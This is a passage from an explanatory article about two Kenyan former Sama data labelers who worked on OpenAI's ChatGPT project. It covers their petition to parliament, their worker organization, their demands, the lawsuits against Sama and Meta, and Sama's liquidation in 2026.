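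Cori Crider, a director of Foxglove, which supported the petitioners, told Rowe she didn't think the government would reply anytime soon, and the Ministry of Labour declined to comment. The closest thing to an official answer came in 2024, when the ministry's secretary for occupational safety and health, Musa Nyandusi, told The Standard that the government had recognized loopholes in its safety policy.

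Parliament has acted faster for other workers in the digital economy. An association of motorcycle taxi and delivery riders who work through apps petitioned for legal recognition and protection. A committee received the petition in September 2024, and the House adopted the committee's report in April 2025. The riders' success suggests that the subject of platform work was not the obstacle.

### Techworker Community Africa

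TCA works with individual workers and does not need an employer's recognition or a vote in parliament. According to TIME, it educates African AI workers and students about their rights, helps them avoid insecure short-term contracts, and campaigns for better wages and mental health support. According to its website, it also offers psychological support and career training.

Sources disagree about who founded Techworker Community Africa. TIME says Okinyi founded it in 2024 with his "meager savings", and he called himself "Founder and CEO" in the CERECK interview that December. The group's website names five founders: Okinyi, Mathenge, Kings Korodi, Ogallo Albert and Terry Mghoi. Korodi also worked on the OpenAI project. The accounts are compatible if the five started the group together and Okinyi paid to set up the NGO, but neither source explains it this way.

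The size of the organization is also uncertain. CERECK's introduction says TCA represents more than 400 workers, but a page later Okinyi describes it as a community of more than 4,000. The smaller number matches TIME's figure for the union, which Okinyi also led, so CERECK probably confused the two groups. The larger number is TCA's own, and its website also uses it for the workers it can supply to clients, offering teams of "1-4000+". It may therefore count everyone on a contact list or hiring roster, not just active members.

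TCA offers these teams because it is a for-profit data agency as well as an NGO. A company that needs data labelers, researchers or content moderators can describe its project and budget in a 30-minute call, and TCA then draws up a plan and assembles a team. The founders also mention a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), whose members typically make decisions by voting through software on a blockchain.

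The agency could give workers an alternative to firms like Sama and pay for the NGO's training. But it puts Techworker Community Africa (TCA) in the position Sama held, between a client who wants a low price and workers who want a good wage. TCA promises clients work done "quickly and affordably" and workers an "equitable exchange of labor", but doesn't state what it pays workers or how much of the client's fee it keeps. Publishing those two numbers would let workers judge whether it treats them better than Sama did. It would also help if someone other than TCA handled complaints from the agency's workers.

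Little is known about what TCA did in 2025 and 2026. The 2026 Sundance profiles still describe Okinyi as its chief executive and Mathenge as a co-founder. Both men joined a panel about Valerie Veatch's documentary *Ghost in the Machine*, in which they appear. The panel shows that they remained active as speakers, but not how many people TCA trained or whether its agency found clients.

### What they want

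Mathenge made his 2024 documentary for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers investigate their own workplaces with researchers' help. He wanted to record how the workers formed their union so that data workers elsewhere could do the same. Okinyi, Korodi and a third former Sama worker, Maureen, appear in the film, and one of the researchers, Adio Dinika, traveled to Nairobi to help with the interviews. Mathenge set out his demands in the text that accompanies the film.

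He asks companies for a living wage, transparent pay and performance bonuses. He wants open and inclusive recruitment, and training that leads to better jobs, partly through partnerships with schools and universities. He also calls for industry-wide labor standards and wants unions to help set working conditions.

The demand for performance bonuses is a little surprising because Sama's commission already rewarded speed, and workers said pressure to be productive was one reason they missed counseling. A bonus for accuracy alone, or one that counts counseling as working time, would avoid some of this problem. The petition deals more directly with the danger of the material.

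Okinyi told CERECK that AI brings Africa "both opportunity and exploitation". He said it could improve access to services and help economies grow, but that the people who label data and moderate content work in unsafe conditions for wages that don't reflect the value they create. He calls this "digital colonialism", in which large technology companies, mostly from rich countries, use the labor, resources and data of poorer ones without a fair return. He compares the companies' lobbying of senior officials to the gifts that slave traders gave African chiefs.

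He told TIME that "the biggest problem is that workers are not informed of their rights". This explains why TCA concentrates on education, and it fits the petitioners' complaint that their contracts didn't describe the job properly. But the union's history suggests that ignorance is not the main obstacle, since the people who joined in secret knew they had a right to organize and were afraid to use it. Training helps workers recognize a bad contract, but they can refuse it only if they have another job to take.

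### Would better standards drive the work away?

Labeling work is easy to move. Rowe reported that companies also buy labeling in India, the Philippines and refugee camps in Kenya and Lebanon. If only Kenya raised its standards, clients could send their text elsewhere, and Kenyan workers could lose the jobs the reforms were meant to improve. Oyange said officials already saw the union as a threat to investment.

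*Kenya tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, describes a court petition by 35 tech workers against a bill before parliament. The workers say the president announced in December 2024 that he would change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. The centre also reports that the majority leader confirmed that technology companies had threatened to withdraw their investments unless the bill passed.

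Mathenge told The Standard that bringing in investors to reduce youth unemployment was "a good thing", but that workers needed decent conditions. If companies provided both jobs and decent conditions, he said, "we will have no reason to fight". Okinyi is more skeptical and says that companies use the "illusion" of job creation to justify exploitation. Both men argue that creating jobs isn't enough if the jobs are bad, but this doesn't show that better jobs would stay in Kenya.

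The figures from the OpenAI contracts support their case. If Sama had doubled an agent's pay of $1.44 an hour and passed on the whole cost, OpenAI's $12.50 hourly fee would have risen by about 12%, before any extra tax. Some clients would leave over an increase of that size, but a company that chose Sama partly for its ethical reputation might not. Better warnings and qualified counselors would probably cost less than doubling pay. Withdrawing a company's license, as the petition requested, would end its jobs in Kenya at once.

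The risk also depends on the kind of work. A company can send English text to any country with enough English speakers, so the kind of labeling Okinyi and Mathenge did is especially easy to move. Moderation in Amharic or Swahili is harder to move because it needs people who know the language and the local politics.

Mathenge's call for industry-wide standards is a better reply to the objection than his remark about investors, because a client gains little by moving if the same rules apply at the next site. Udbhav Tiwari of Mozilla, the browser company, made a similar point to BusinessLIVE, warning of a "race to the bottom" when an industry grows by offering its workers few protections. But a Kenyan union can't set rules for India or the Philippines. Shared standards would require unions in several countries to cooperate, or clients such as OpenAI to write the same conditions into every outsourcing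 contract.

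## What recognition did they receive, and what has changed since?

TIME named Mathenge one of the 100 most influential people in AI in 2023, and Okinyi a year later. Sama, their former employer, lost its contract with Meta in April 2026 and was liquidating by November. Former Facebook moderators are still suing both companies in Kenya. The country does not appear to have adopted any rule specific to data work. The two men drew a lot of attention to the labor behind ChatGPT, but most of what has happened to Sama since then has other causes.

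### The TIME lists

Mathenge was on TIME's 2023 list, the magazine's first of this kind, but Okinyi was not, although people sometimes say both were. The list also included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Musau (2023), in *Kenya's Richard Mathenge makes Time Magazine's list of 100 most influential people*, reported that TIME praised Mathenge for championing the human labor that makes language models safer to use. Mathenge told the magazine that the workers behind AI "are being treated as trash".

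Musau also wrote that TIME had recognized Mathenge for advancing AI's influence across the world. That is an odd description, since he was on the list for organizing workers and criticizing how technology companies treat them.

TIME included Okinyi on its September 2024 list. It wrote that he had helped make ChatGPT a success "at great personal cost", and credited him with exposing conditions at Sama and organizing since then.

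The listings are good evidence that the two men drew attention, but they don't independently confirm what the men said about Sama. Perrigo, who broke the OpenAI story in TIME, also wrote Okinyi's profile, and he attributes the claims about low pay and illness to Okinyi.

TIME's owner and co-chair, Marc Benioff, is the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, which is an investor in Sama. TIME disclosed this link below the profile. If the link affected the profile, it probably made the coverage kinder to Sama.

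Okinyi and Mathenge also received smaller recognition through their Sundance Collab profiles and their panel on *Ghost in the Machine*. They took part as speakers and interview subjects, not as Sundance prizewinners.

### How Sama lost the Meta contract

TIME reported in 2024 that OpenAI no longer worked with Sama. Sama, not OpenAI, had canceled the work in early 2022. Sama left content moderation in 2023 but continued to label data for Meta.

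Meta ended that arrangement in April 2026. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that Sama had tried and failed to keep the work. The 1,108 layoffs equaled almost a third of Sama's 2023 Kenyan workforce, although the company's size may have changed by 2026.

Sama attributed the loss to changes in its client's programs, according to the Kenyan news site HapaKenya (2026), which also reported speculation about a privacy scandal. On 31 March, Kenya's data protection commissioner had confirmed that it was investigating alleged privacy violations involving Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, which have a built-in camera. Workers had alleged that they were asked to view private footage from the glasses, including footage of people in bathrooms and people having sex. Meta had already paused its work with Sama in March, according to the e-commerce newsletter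 Shopifreaks (*Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000 Kenyan*, 2026).

The glasses are a plausible cause because the allegations, the pause and the end of the contract came within weeks of each other. Okinyi and Mathenge, by contrast, had been criticizing Sama publicly for almost three years. Meta's internal messages about the contract would show whether the glasses were the reason.

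If the allegations are true, Sama's workers still saw disturbing or intimate material after the company left content moderation. Someone hired to label footage of everyday life would have even less reason to expect such material than the OpenAI labelers, who at least knew that they should see a counselor. This supports the petition's request to treat harmful content as a workplace hazard, because a rule limited to content moderators would not have covered the people who labeled the footage.

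Workers also had only six days' notice of the layoffs, according to Shopifreaks. Sama said it had issued the notices under section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act, which requires at least a month's notice of redundancies. Both accounts could be accurate if the work stopped after six days and Sama paid wages for the rest of the notice period. The law also requires an employer to notify an affected worker's union, another right that the moderators' union would struggle to use without registration.

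Sama promised the workers counseling and help finding new work. It also said it would continue to label data and evaluate AI models, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*, but seven months later it was closing.

### The lawsuits and the liquidation

On 9 November 2026, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was winding down its operations and selling its assets. He had seen a letter to its creditors. The lawsuits are most likely those of the former Facebook moderators, the largest known claims against the company. Losing the Meta contract presumably made the lawsuits harder to survive, since Sama had less income to pay its lawyers.

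Daniel Motaung sued Meta and Sama in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, poor mental health support and union busting, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit*. In March 2023, more than 180 moderators who had lost their jobs filed a second suit, alleging unfair dismissal and that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Neither case concerns the work for OpenAI. Sama denies Motaung's allegations, and Meta says it never employed the moderators and that Kenyan courts have no jurisdiction over it. Mediation in the second case failed in 2023, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to proceed against Meta, according to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. A judge later refused to pause the moderators' case while Meta sought a further appeal, the newspaper Mwananchi reported. In April 2026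 the labor court, which had combined the two cases, ordered a Meta director and several of Sama's witnesses to appear for cross-examination, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The court had yet to set a hearing date, and there was no known judgment on the main claims by November 2026.

The amount the moderators are seeking is uncertain. The news agency AP reported that some 185 moderators were seeking $1.6 billion, or about $8.6 million each. That seems very high, and reporters may have taken the number from a separate suit over hate speech in Ethiopia. Nothias writes that the petitioners in that suit want Meta to create a fund of 1.6 billion for victims.

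A smaller suit gives a more plausible idea of the sums. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports that 30 moderators want about $28 million from Meta and Sama's Kenyan company, which works out at 120 million shillings, or roughly $930,000, per person. The total is seven times the value of Sama's Facebook moderation contract, so even a modest lawsuit could threaten an outsourcing firm if the court made it pay a large share.

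In a liquidation, the liquidator sells the company's assets and pays its creditors in an order set by law. Lenders with a claim on particular assets usually come first. Kenya's Insolvency Act puts recent unpaid wages ahead of ordinary debts, up to a limit for each employee. Damages for psychological harm would normally rank with ordinary debts, and a pending lawsuit may need a court's permission to continue.

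Sama's liquidation makes Meta's liability much more important to the moderators. For example, suppose a court orders Sama to pay a former moderator 1 million shillings, but Sama has only enough left to pay ordinary creditors 10% of what it owes them. The moderator would receive 100,000 shillings. If the court also holds Meta liable for the same harm, the moderator can try to collect the other 900,000 from Meta, which has far more money.

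It also matters which company is liquidating, the American parent or the Kenyan subsidiary that employed the workers. An American liquidation of the parent would not automatically dissolve the subsidiary, but a subsidiary with no clients and no money from its parent might have little to pay anyone.

The OpenAI labelers are not known to have sued Sama or OpenAI. Kenya's Employment Act generally gives workers three years to bring a claim, and the project ended in March 2022, so an ordinary employment claim would probably be too late. A petition based on constitutional rights, like Motaung's, has no fixed deadline, although a judge can reject one filed after a long, unexplained delay. Even if the labelers won, they would face the same problem collecting money from Sama.

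Liquidation could also make the disputes about the OpenAI project harder to settle. Sama's payroll, counseling records and labeling logs would resolve many of the open questions about Okinyi and Mathenge's testimony, but a liquidator normally keeps a company's records only for a limited time. The Facebook cases give the parties a reason to preserve Sama's files, though not necessarily those from the OpenAI work.

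### Has Kenya changed its rules?

Kenya does not appear to have adopted any law or regulation specifically for data labeling or content moderation. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that in November 2026 The Oversight Lab, a human rights organization that works on technology in Africa, was still calling for tighter regulation of outsourcing. It also wanted compensation for data workers and investigations of the companies. Okinyi, Mathenge and their two colleagues had asked parliament for an investigation and regulation more than three years earlier.

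The government may be reluctant to act because it wants the jobs. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that this has led the government, in effect, to side with Meta. The article is an opinion piece about the Ethiopian case, but the same motive would apply to data labeling and would help explain the bill that Kenyan tech workers are challenging in court.

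So far, workers have gained more from the courts than from parliament. In 2023 a judge described Meta as the moderators' "true employer", partly because they used Facebook's software. The court also ordered Facebook to provide them with medical and psychological care. These were early rulings and could be reversed at trial. The moderators later asked the court to hold Meta in contempt, and it refused.

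A similar final judgment could affect other clients of outsourcing firms, including AI companies. Nothias explains that Motaung's lawyers established jurisdiction partly by pointing to the money Meta makes from Kenyan users. Many AI companies now have paying users in Kenya too, but a court would still have to decide how much control the client had over the workers. OpenAI says it left managing the labelers to Sama, which might make it look less like an employer than Meta does.

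The Facebook case may also help show whether the Ministry of Labour protected young workers, a question raised in the petition. According to Capital Business, people who gave sworn statements on behalf of Kenya's occupational safety authorities must also face cross-examination. Their evidence could show whether inspectors looked at Sama's Nairobi office and what they knew about the psychological risks.

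Motaung's demands go further than the petition's. According to BHRRC, he wants outsourced moderators to have the same pay scale and health care as Meta's own employees, and he wants an independent human rights audit of Sama's Nairobi office. The audit would have little purpose once Sama closes. Equal pay would be a much bigger change. Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, defended the company's wages by saying that paying substantially more would "distort local labor markets".

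### What can be credited to Okinyi and Mathenge?

Okinyi and Mathenge contributed most clearly by speaking under their own names. Perrigo had already revealed the OpenAI project with the help of anonymous workers, but other reporters couldn't easily interview them. Much of the later coverage, including Hao's book, relies on people who were willing to be named. OpenAI also replied publicly to the petition.

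Their public advocacy could not have played a similar role in Sama's earlier decisions, because Sama had dropped OpenAI and announced its exit from content moderation before either man is known to have spoken publicly. Mathenge says he complained to a director while the project was running, but there is no evidence that this influenced the cancellation. Motaung and the dismissed Facebook moderators had also filed their lawsuits before the union vote.

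A better argument is that the two men contributed indirectly to Sama's later decline. Their testimony damaged the ethical reputation that had helped Sama win clients, and companies that wanted an ethical supplier may have gone elsewhere without saying why. However, Meta kept giving Sama work for almost three years after the men went public, even though Meta was a defendant in the moderators' lawsuits and knew the allegations well. A list of Sama's clients from 2022 to 2026 would show whether others left sooner.

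They may also have influenced the pay and safety rules that OpenAI now says it sets for subcontractors. Public criticism may well have been one reason for those rules if OpenAI wrote or tightened them after the 2023 interviews. If the rules already existed in 2021, the more serious question would be why OpenAI didn't enforce them at Sama.

The TIME lists do not seem to have brought many workers into the union, whose reported membership barely changed in the year after Mathenge's listing. TIME cites an estimate that there are probably millions of data labelers worldwide. Even if there were only 1 million, the union's roughly 400 members would be about 0.04% of them. Some labelers may have learned about their rights from the coverage without joining anything, but nobody appears to have measured this.

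The two men's petition included a request to withdraw licenses, but closing Sama was not their main demand. More than 1,100 people in Nairobi lost their jobs when the Meta contract ended, and there is no evidence that the work went to an employer that treats its workers better.
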